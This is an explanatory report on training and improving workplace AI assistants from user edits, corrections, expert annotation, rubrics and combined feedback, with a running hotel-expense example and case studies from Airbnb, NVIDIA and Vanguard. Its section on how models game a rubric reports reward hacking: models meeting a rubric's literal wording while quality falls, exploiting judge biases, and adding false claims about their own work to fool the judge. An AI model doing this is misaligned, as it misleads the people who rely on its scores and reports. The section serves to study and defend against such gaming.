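Users can give feedback by editing a draft, without explaining the change. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply for a finance officer to send that reads "You can claim £150 for the hotel." The officer changes it to "You can claim £150 for the hotel, or £180 with your manager's approval." Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one such edit can serve as three kinds of training data.

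| Training data | In the example | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| A target to imitate | The officer's final text | Makes each word of that text more likely |
| A preference pair | The final text beats the draft | Raises the final text relative to the draft |
| A cost | The officer inserted six words | Favours drafts that need fewer changes |

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the final text. Here it is six words, or 0.86 when divided by the seven words of the draft. It measures how much of the text changed, which can be very different from how much the change mattered. If the draft had given the cap as £200 and the officer had corrected only that figure, the distance would have been just 0.14, although the mistake would have been much worse.

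Training a model to imitate edited texts works best when users fix everything that needs fixing. Misra and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the smallest chance that a user's edit turns a draft into the ideal text. They prove that editing shrinks the gap between the assistant's writing and the ideal to at most $1-\gamma$ of its original size. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, at most a fifth of the gap remains. If users usually fix one thing and send the reply, $\gamma$ may be 0.1, and as much as 90% of the gap could remain. A model that imitates the edited texts will reproduce whatever gap remains.

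A preference pair can still be sound after a partial edit, because the final text only has to be better than the draft. The proof rests on an assumption about how people edit:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the user changes draft $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal assistant. If the ideal assistant is four times as likely to include the manager's approval as to leave it out, then users must be four times as likely to add that clause as to delete it. Under this assumption, the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model, as DPO requires.

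Misra and colleagues tested these ideas with a Llama model that wrote summaries and emails for simulated users, each with several hidden preferences. Thorough editors applied all of these preferences to every draft, and partial editors applied only some. The figures show how much editing the trained models' drafts needed from a thorough editor, as a share of the draft's length.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
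|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitation worked well when the edits were thorough and was almost useless when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Preference pairs worked well for emails, but for summaries with thorough edits they produced worse results than no training. Models trained on pairs also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. Combining the two methods worked extremely well for summaries but barely helped for emails with partial edits.

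For the last row, the researchers kept all the trained models and had a program choose among them for new work. The program gradually favoured the model whose drafts needed the least editing, while still occasionally using the others. This method never came first but was always close to the best. The researchers used the amount of editing only here, because they found training directly on it too hard to implement. They call for tests with real people, whose edits will be less consistent than a simulated user's.

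### Turning edits into written preferences

A company that doesn't want to change a model's weights can still learn from edits. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for turning them into written instructions. After a substantial edit, a language model compares the draft with the final text and describes the preference that would explain the change, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores this description with a record of the task. For a new task, it looks up the preferences from the most similar past tasks, usually five, merges them and adds the result to the prompt.

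The preference is written in plain words, so the user can read and change it. A finance officer who sees "The user prefers to omit the approval step" in the list can delete it. Nobody could read or delete the preference this way if it were stored as a change to the model's weights.

In tests with a simulated user, the method cut the total edit distance over 200 tasks by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. This reduction depended on matching preferences to tasks. When the researchers inferred one preference from the first few edits and applied it to every task, summaries needed about 35% more editing than with no learning. The same could happen if a company used the chatty style of its internal newsletter in replies to complaints.

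Gao and colleagues asked three people to edit drafts to fit preferences they were given. They left 60% of the method's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% for a version that had the true preferences in its prompt. The result is encouraging, but the study was small and didn't test how well the method infers preferences from the edits of people following their own judgement.

### An unedited draft is not an approved draft

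Gao and colleagues treat a draft with little or no editing as evidence that the inferred preference was right. Misra and colleagues call leaving a draft unchanged an "empty edit" with a cost of zero. This is reasonable in their experiments because the simulated users read every draft. At work, an untouched draft is as ambiguous as code that stays in a file. The finance officer may have approved the draft, skimmed it or been in a hurry.

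Suppose ten of the assistant's next 100 drafts contain an error. The officer reads half of the drafts carefully and corrects the five that contain errors. The other 50 go out unread. The log now contains 95 unedited drafts with a perfect score, including five that are wrong.

Imitation would train the model to repeat the five errors, and a reward based on the amount of editing would score the drafts containing them as ideal. A preference pair does no harm, because the draft and the final text are identical and the two terms in the DPO loss cancel out. A company that isn't sure its staff read the drafts could therefore train only on preference pairs from edited drafts, though it would learn nothing from the rest. It could also have staff mark each draft as checked before they send it.

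### Personal and general corrections

Even a careful correction may be right for only one person. In one of the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it should be vegan. The request was fair, but a model shouldn't learn from it to make every pasta recipe vegan. The researchers used an AI model to assess each piece of negative feedback, and it judged that 47.9% would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. A human annotator who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86% of them.

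The other half can't simply go into shared training data, because users want incompatible things. Jin and colleagues estimated the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About half preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. Roughly 60% wanted expert-level answers, while 24% wanted something a beginner could follow. A single model trained on all their corrections would get conflicting feedback about length and difficulty.

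People at work often need different information because they have different jobs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *One Prompt Does Not Fit All* that a project manager reading a status email needs deadlines and owners, while a financial analyst reading the same email needs budget items and risks. In their pilot survey of 50 internal users, 72% said they routinely edited general-purpose AI output to suit their role.

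Li and colleagues therefore keep a separate prompt for each user. When the user marks an extracted item for revision or deletion, an AI model edits the relevant line of that user's prompt. For example, if a technical lead keeps deleting team announcements, the instruction to extract "all team-relevant updates" narrows to items with an owner and a deadline. In 200 comparisons, twenty professionals preferred the output of a prompt adapted to their role over that of a standard prompt 71% of the time. But the feedback used to adapt the prompts came from AI-simulated users. A common cause of failure was that a user's preferences contradicted each other, so no single prompt could satisfy them all.

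A filter for personal feedback could also discard an organisation's norms by mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat "I don't like your tone" as subjective in their instructions, which is sensible for a public chatbot. But at a bank that requires a formal tone in replies to complaints, the same remark from a supervisor may be a correction that applies to every such reply. The filter would need the bank's own rules to detect this. It would also need a category for team norms, since many practices are shared by a team but not by everyone.

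### When the employee is mistaken

Suppose the assistant correctly answers that the hotel cap is £150, and the employee replies, "No, it went up to £200 in January." The employee believes this, but the increase applied only to another country.

This correction looks excellent because it is specific, includes the fix, and would matter to everyone who asks about hotels. It appears to identify a factual error, so the filter for personal feedback would probably keep it. If the assistant then changed its answer to £200, the revision would pass a check on whether it followed the feedback.

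Jin and colleagues' method would have the model rewrite the answer with £200 and pair it with the original as the dispreferred answer. The reward model might reject the rewrite, but only if it had information about the real cap. With Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, the outcome depends on how far the employee's message lowers the model's probability of "£150". If it falls from 90% to 10%, the signal for that figure is −2.20, and training makes the one part of the answer that should have stayed less likely. If the policy page is in the model's context and the probability falls only to 85%, the signal is −0.06.

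An edit would cause the same trouble. If the employee changed £150 to £200 in a drafted claim, a model trained to imitate the edit would learn the false figure, while a score based on edit distance would rate the draft as nearly perfect. Misra and colleagues' assumption also fails here. If a rumour about the new cap has spread, many people will change the right figure to the wrong one and hardly anyone will change it back, so collecting more edits would make the model more confident in the mistake. Gao and colleagues' method might store a note such as "the user prefers a £200 cap", which is just as wrong, but someone in finance could read and remove it.

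A mistaken thumbs-down on the same answer would also make "£150" less likely, but it would not indicate which figure should replace it. A correction does, which makes it very useful when it is accurate but means that a mistaken one trains the assistant to give a particular wrong figure.

The company can catch this case by checking the claimed cap against the travel policy before it trains on the message. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the hint shown to the model could include principles for interpreting feedback, and the policy text would be an obvious addition, though they have not tested this. If the message and the policy disagree, the company should keep the message out of the training data and ask finance which is right. The employee may have misread an announcement, or finance may have raised the cap and forgotten to update the page.

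## Expert annotation and the organisation's norms

If an employee claims the hotel cap has risen to £200, someone in finance can check the travel policy. Other questions about how a company wants its work done are harder to settle because nobody has written down the answer, or nobody has decided it. Expert annotation can expose these gaps as well as produce training labels, but the expert who judges an answer isn't always entitled to decide the norm it should follow.

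### Four kinds of norm

An organisational norm can be a written rule, an unwritten practice, a precedent from a past case or a point the organisation hasn't decided yet, and a single hotel claim can involve all four.

| Kind of norm | Hotel example | What could reveal it | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Claims above £150 a night need a manager's approval | An expert's check of answers against the policy | The policy's owner in finance |
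| Unwritten practice | Finance staff ask whether cheaper hotels were full before they query a claim | Experienced staff's edits and conversations | The head of the finance team |
| Precedent | A manager approved £180 in Edinburgh during the festival | Records of past decisions, with reasons | The manager for that claim, finance for later ones |
| Undecided point | The policy doesn't say whether £150 includes breakfast | Experts who still disagree after discussion | The policy's owner, who has to make a decision |

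A company should check whether an unwritten practice is acceptable before training a model on it. If finance staff routinely pay claims without receipts, a model trained to imitate them will learn to ignore the rule requiring receipts. The head of the team may approve of this habit, or may not know about it and object.

The Edinburgh approval shows that an exception is possible, but it doesn't entitle the next employee to one. If the record contained only "£180 approved", the assistant would wrongly learn that it does. The company should store each precedent with the reason, the date and whether finance wants the decision to apply to later claims.

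No feedback signal can reveal the answer to a question nobody has decided. If two of three finance officers think that £150 includes breakfast, using the majority verdict as a label would create a company rule that nobody with the authority to do so had decided on.

### From sample cases to labels

An annotation project usually goes through these steps:

1. Choose real requests and answers at random, including ones that users never rated, as Adobe did for its error audit. Add some rare but serious cases and analyse them separately.
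2. Write instructions that explain what to judge, which documents to consult and what to do when they don't settle the question.
3. Have at least two experts judge each answer without seeing each other's verdicts.
4. Measure how much the experts agree.
5. Have someone with authority over the rule review the disputed answers and record why the experts differed.
6. Revise the instructions and repeat the process with new cases.

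*Data Annotation as Measurement* distinguishes between annotators who break a clear instruction and instructions that allow several labels, two problems that look alike in the labels. A finance officer who misreads £180 as £130 has made a mistake, but one who approves an answer about breakfast may have followed the instructions. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adds that clearer wording can fix vague instructions but not material that is itself ambiguous.

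A small pilot can remove many avoidable disputes between annotators. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 samples to find missing rules and revised its guidelines before five people labelled each sample independently. The five people each chose a different label in only about 1% of cases, and the remaining disagreement was concentrated in particular borderline cases.

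*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a useful way to handle the disputes that remain. An adjudicator looked at the same cancer patients' records as the two original annotators, and could accept either answer or give a new one. The adjudicator also noted the type of dispute, such as a slip that wouldn't affect treatment, a real clinical difference or a question with more than one defensible reading. A company that kept similar notes would know whether to correct a label, retrain an annotator or ask finance for a decision.

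### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Imagine that two finance officers each approve or reject the same 200 answers:

| | Officer B approves | Officer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A approves | 125 | 15 |
| Officer A rejects | 15 | 45 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. This sounds high, but each officer approves 70% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random. Both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which adds up to 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

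$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.64$$

The officers therefore achieved about 64% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of approvals and rejections. If both officers approved 90% of the answers and still agreed on 85%, chance alone would produce 82% agreement and kappa would be only 0.17. A company whose assistant is usually right can therefore get a low kappa from experts who rarely disagree, so it should look at the raw agreement too.

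The company will learn more from reading the 30 disputed answers than from either figure. If 24 of them concern hotels that include breakfast, the officers are probably applying different rules about breakfast. Carelessness is more likely if the disputes have nothing in common and the officers contradict their own earlier verdicts when they judge the same answers again a month later.

### When careful experts disagree

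Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples, the psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

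The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for this, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

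Averaging these scores would give most of the 170 replies about a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve such disagreements and learn from them. This makes sense in medicine, where several approaches are legitimate, but a company can often decide whether its assistant must say that it is an AI. It can then put a yes-or-no question in the instructions, which should remove most of the disagreement.

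Three people are a small sample, and Jafari and colleagues accept that longer practice might have made the scores more consistent. Agreement is also unusually difficult in psychiatry. They cite trials of DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Finance officers should agree more when applying the hotel cap, but perhaps not when judging whether a client dinner was reasonable.

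### Model answers and rubrics

The most direct way to train a model on expertise is to have it imitate experts' answers. This shows the model one acceptable answer to each request, but not which parts matter. A rubric, a written list of criteria, can score any answer the model writes.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a reward for reinforcement learning:

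$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to request $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of common mistakes 0.9. With those weights, a short rubric for the hotel question might look like this:

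| Criterion | Weight | Refusal that omits the approval steps | Refusal with the steps | "Yes, you can claim £180" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the cap in the current policy (£150) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says that £180 needs a manager's approval | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains how to ask for approval | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Doesn't suggest a way round the cap, such as splitting the bill | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
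| Gives the conclusion first | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Unlike a thumbs-down, the rubric credits the first refusal for the correct cap and withholds credit only for the missing steps and late conclusion. Anyone in finance can also read the criteria and object to them.

Gunjal and colleagues tested several kinds of expert input on medical questions. They trained small models with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, and tested them on another 1,000 prompts from the set.

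| What the training used | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall score for each answer | 23.9% |
| A judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards rubrics, because HealthBench uses rubrics to score answers. In the main experiments, the same AI model also scored both the training answers and the medical test answers, so some of the improvement could reflect that model's scoring biases. But rubrics also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, where rubric training beat training on a judge's overall scores by up to 7% in relative terms.

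These results suggest a method that needs little of an expert's time. A finance officer could write one good answer about hotel claims, have an AI model draft a rubric from it and then check the draft. The rubric has to be specific to the request, since one fixed list with items such as "response is concise" did worse in the main experiments. The exact weights of the criteria seem less important. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the score, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%.

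### Why partial credit helps

Rubrics also help because they can give different scores to answers that a pass-or-fail reward would score the same. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that request. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers will get eight identical scores about 43% of the time ($0.1^8 + 0.9^8$).

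Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, applied this idea at the investment company Vanguard. They trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria:

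- keeping the meaning of the question (0.35)
- keeping its key names and figures (0.25)
- adding terms that narrow the search (0.25)
- writing a clean query (0.15)

In one study, researchers checked an AI judge's rubric scores against experts' grades before training. They then combined the rubric scores with an automatic score for whether the search found the answer.

With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward for the model to learn from. A more detailed automatic search score raised this to 41.4%, but the trained model still put the answer among the top three documents 71.9% of the time, the same as searching with the original question. Adding the experts' rubric raised the model's rate to as much as 74.0%.

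A two-point gain is well worth the effort of grading about 100 examples. However, the tests used a public set of general questions, not Vanguard's documents, so it is unclear how well the approach would work with a company's own terms and rules.

### How models game a rubric

An answer can meet every criterion in the hotel rubric and still mislead the employee. For example, a lenient judge could give full marks to "You can claim £180. The cap is £150 a night, higher claims need a manager's approval, and you can request it in the expenses system", although an employee who reads only the first sentence will submit the claim without approval. Finance could prevent this by giving zero to any answer that tells the employee to go ahead without approval.

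*RubricArmor* (2026) cites research in which some models learned to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while their answers got worse overall, and others exploited the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. Training can therefore raise the score by increasing the bias, for instance by making answers longer or more flattering. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions models that added wordy evaluations of their own work to fool the judge. An answer about hotels might end by claiming that it has "fully explained the approval process" when it hasn't.

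*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the criteria at random in each training step, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. It also measures over-optimisation by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. A constant gap between their scores could just mean that one judge is more generous, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

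The stronger judge can be wrong too, so a company should also have finance officers read some of the highest-scoring answers. The company doesn't need an AI judge for criteria that a program can check, such as whether the figure in the answer matches the policy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, reports a case where combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

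### Written critiques

Experts can often say what is wrong with an answer much faster than they can write a better one. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) at Microsoft collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals for *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*. The professionals saw three AI-written answers to a question about a company, chose the best, and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it.

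An AI model then revised the answers in two ways, once using the written comments and once using only the votes, from which it had to infer why the winner had won. For 50 questions on which the first group had largely agreed, another 100 professionals rated the winning answer and its two revisions without knowing which was which. The winning answers averaged 6.87 out of 10, the revisions based on comments 7.33 and those based on votes 7.29.

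Both revisions beat the original, but the difference between them was too small to be meaningful. The comments did produce different changes, such as more tables and summaries. For one question about T-Mobile's profit margins, reviewers had asked for more recent data, with the latest year first. The version based on comments scored 8.3, compared with 5.7 for the original and 7.8 for the version based on votes. The method based on votes was better at removing irrelevant material, and cut one answer from 1,643 words to 478.

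Revision seemed to harm the best answers. Answers first rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while some of the weakest gained up to 4. Part of this may be chance, because an answer that happened to draw generous reviewers will tend to score lower when it is rated again. Still, a company has little reason to rewrite answers that its experts consider excellent.

Ling and colleagues used the critiques to build rubrics and test data, but did not train a model on them. Their rubric covers qualities many businesses want, namely depth, clarity, structure, summaries and citations, but not the rules of any one company. A company could use the same procedure with its own finance officers, who would be more likely to ask for the approver's name than for better headings.

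### Storing rules outside the model

An assistant can also store an expert's ruling in memory without any training, like the rules that Tablan and colleagues' bank assistant stored. For hotel claims, a rule could read, "When a claim exceeds the cap in the current travel policy, say that a manager must approve it and link to the approval form." Finance can read this rule, and can correct or delete it on the day the process changes.

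The approach also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections after failed attempts. The stored rules helped other models too. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% without memory to 28.9% with the rules Sonnet had accumulated. A company that changes its AI supplier could therefore keep what its experts taught the old assistant.

Each task in the test came up four times, so the results show that the assistant can learn from recurring situations, but not that it can handle new kinds of request. Storing a rule also doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. When learning from corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success on the next attempt at the same task only 65% of the time.

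Under its instructions, the assistant had to give the bank's documents priority over its memory. Before any important action, it had to follow the relevant verified rule or explain why the rule didn't apply. No person reviewed the rules in this test, but a company should probably require human review. Each rule could list who approved it and when to check it again.

### Learning unwritten practice from top performers

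Experts can't always write down what they do well. The best support agents may know when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer without being able to state a rule. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant whose makers tried to capture such skills from past conversations.

The assistant helped technical support agents for a large American software company by suggesting replies to customers. Its makers fine-tuned a version of GPT on customer conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They also marked the conversations handled by agents the company considered top performers. They trained the model further to favour replies that showed empathy and gave appropriate technical documents.

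The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the staggered timing to compare agents who had access with those who didn't yet. Their data covered 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats. Access raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

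The assistant may have spread good practice. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. When the assistant failed to offer suggestions because of an outage, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before using it, so they seem to have learned something from it.

But the study only compares agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't, so it can't show how much the top-performer labels contributed. The gains could also have come from GPT's general writing ability, the outcome labels or the links to technical documents. A direct test would give similar agents two versions of the assistant that differed only in whether the training data identified the top performers.

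The choice of top performers also matters. The company's standard measures were speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. An agent could do well on these by offering refunds that the policy doesn't allow, and a model trained on that agent's chats could learn to offer them too. Someone responsible for the policy should review a sample of the conversations before training.

Some informal practices are easy to collect directly. Raymond told Employee Benefit News that top agents kept spreadsheets of phrases that worked well. A company could ask for those spreadsheets, credit and pay the agents who made them, and have a manager check the contents.

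The best agents gained little from the assistant, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, similarly found that top agents worked faster but provided worse service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that top agents came to follow the assistant's suggestions more closely. If these agents contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. The company could keep some experienced agents' chats free of suggestions to protect quality and preserve a source of new practices.

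### Cost, changing rules and local knowledge

Experts are expensive, but a company doesn't need them to judge everything. At three minutes an answer, two finance officers can each judge the same 200 answers in 20 hours in total. Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write one business brief, but less than five minutes to critique a set of drafts. Each of their questions drew about seven critiques, so the total time per question was nearer 20 minutes, still far less than writing a brief takes. Short tasks don't guarantee careful work, though. Nearly a third of the comments on how to improve an answer were blank or no more than five words long.

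Expert labels also go out of date. If finance raises the cap to £170, every model answer and stored rule that mentions £150 becomes wrong, and an assistant that has learned the old figure may keep repeating it. The company can avoid much of this by keeping the figure on the policy page and training the assistant to look it up. The first criterion in the hotel rubric refers to the current policy for the same reason. Dating each label also makes it easier to find the affected ones after a change. Bansal and colleagues at Vanguard advise checking a rubric again whenever the subject, the documents or the panel of experts changes.

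Outside experts may know the profession but not the company. An accountant can judge an answer about tax, yet may not know that the Edinburgh office books its hotels through an agent. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports similar problems at companies that label data for systems such as computer vision. Annotators who didn't know what the data was for made poor decisions about what was relevant, and information got lost when work passed between teams. Outside experts can still check answers against professional standards, provided someone inside the company checks them against local practice.

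Inside experts have a different weakness, which is that they already know what the answer means. A finance officer may approve "submit form E7 to your budget holder" without noticing that a new employee doesn't know who that is. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study similarly noted that a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. So finance should decide whether the hotel answer is correct, but the company should also show it to a few recent recruits and ask what they would do next.

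## Combining signals in working systems

Finance can check whether the hotel answer is correct and a new recruit can check whether it is clear, but neither will read every conversation. Organisations that improve an assistant based on how it is used therefore tend to combine several kinds of feedback, often using one to find bad answers and another to decide what was wrong with them.

### Feedback as part of the job at Airbnb

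Airbnb's customer-support staff use an assistant that searches company documents and drafts replies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot in which 40 of these staff gave four kinds of feedback while serving customers:

1. They compared two drafts and recorded how strongly they preferred one.
2. They recorded whether they would use the draft, and why.
3. They marked whether each document behind the draft was relevant.
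4. They noted any policy or practice that the assistant's search had missed.

The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases. Airbnb used the feedback to retrain the models that search for documents, rank them and write the reply. It compared the retrained system with the original and with one trained on labels people made offline in spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

| | Original system | Trained on offline labels | Trained on the pilot's feedback |
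|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents that the search found | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness score | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Updating the models took weeks, down from three months.

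However, the offline labels had already produced roughly 40% to 70% of each gain, and the test cases came from the pilot, which favours the system trained on the pilot's feedback. Airbnb used an AI model to filter out doubtful feedback, which removed 14% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 35% of those for the writing model. Without this filter, training on the pilot's feedback gave the same search and citation scores as training on the offline labels. Filtering the feedback may therefore have mattered as much as collecting it during live work.

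The clearest benefit of combining signals came from a smaller experiment. Training on strong preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but lowered the overlap with people's citations from 0.123 to 0.109. Zhao and colleagues then kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also decided to use. This raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but increased citation overlap to 0.137. One possible reason is that people check a draft's sources more carefully when they have to send it to a customer. Airbnb used its second signal to choose which examples to train on, whereas Meta had added heart reactions to its reward as an extra weighted term and lost some helpfulness.

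Timing mattered only for notes on missing knowledge. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of these notes when staff made them during the case, but with only 63.9% when staff made them afterwards. The other three kinds of feedback were about equally reliable either way. A company with impatient customers could ask staff "What did you have to look up yourself?" during the conversation and leave the other questions until it ends.

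The median times for the four feedback steps add up to nearly six minutes a case, or about an hour a day at the pilot's rate of 11 cases per person. Zhao and colleagues report that these staff stayed as productive as their coworkers, but warn that people may tire of annotating over a longer period.

Retraining the writing model probably helps less when the model is already strong. When Airbnb repeated the training on other models, helpfulness rose from 0.38 to 0.61 for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for one with 70 billion. The notes on missing documents would still be useful with the stronger model, because it can't apply a policy it hasn't been given.

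### NVIDIA's 495 thumbs-down ratings

NVIDIA started with much less feedback. NVInfo, its assistant for employees, is available to more than 30,000 people and received about 2,000 queries a week. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVInfo collected 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months, or roughly one for every 20 queries.

NVInfo first chooses one of seven specialised components, such as those for company policies, holidays or cafeteria menus. It then rephrases the question, searches for documents and writes an answer. The team traced 26 of the thumbs-down ratings (5.25%) to errors in choosing the component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for policies.

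People read 250 of the 495 cases to find rephrasing errors, and the team estimated that these errors caused about 3.2% of the total. In one case, NVInfo expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", although RESS stands for Real Estate and Site Services. The remaining 91.5% had other causes, and the team concluded that searching, ranking and writing needed more work.

An AI judge that helped search for routing errors flagged 140 cases, but only 32 were actual errors. Using its verdicts without checking them would have trained the router on many false corrections.

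The team then fine-tuned a separate small model for each of the two faults. The new router had 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion and learned from part of a set of 685 examples. It chose the right component 96% of the time, the same as the old one. Routing took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26, which few employees would notice in an answer that took about 12 seconds. The main benefit was that the smaller model was cheaper to run.

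For rephrasing, the team had a larger model generate 5,000 artificial examples patterned on four real errors. Accuracy on artificial examples held back from training rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the gain on employees' own questions is unknown. Shukla and colleagues don't report whether ratings improved afterwards.

NVIDIA's ratings were useful because people read the cases behind them and found two specific faults, which the team could work on without changing the model that writes the answers.

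### Different feedback on the same tasks

Airbnb and NVIDIA each tested their own mixture of feedback, so their results can't show which kind works best. The most direct comparison comes from an older study, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), in which paid crowdworkers talked to chatbots that could search the internet. After each reply, they said whether it was good. If it wasn't, they wrote what was wrong and chose whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the search results or something else. They then supplied a better query, marked the relevant passage or wrote a better reply.

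The researchers trained two chatbots, each with about 3 billion weights, on different parts of this feedback. The figures show how many of the chatbots' replies people judged good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad labels | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the faulty component | 42.0% | 56.7% |
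| Component corrections and good-or-bad labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Combining the two signals worked best for both chatbots, and component corrections were the best single signal. SeeKeR also improved more with good-or-bad labels than with better replies, so these labels can be valuable when people give one for every answer.

The low score for written comments may be misleading. The chatbots learned to predict the comments, whereas current models can use a comment to revise an answer. Each kind of feedback also had its own training method, so the scores in the table reflect both the feedback and the method. Xu and colleagues add that real users might refuse to give such detailed feedback.

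A newer experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), supports asking annotators for more detail. Annotators compared pairs of answers, marked passages they liked or disliked, and gave reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing a winner. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time and was trained to prefer each new version to the one before.

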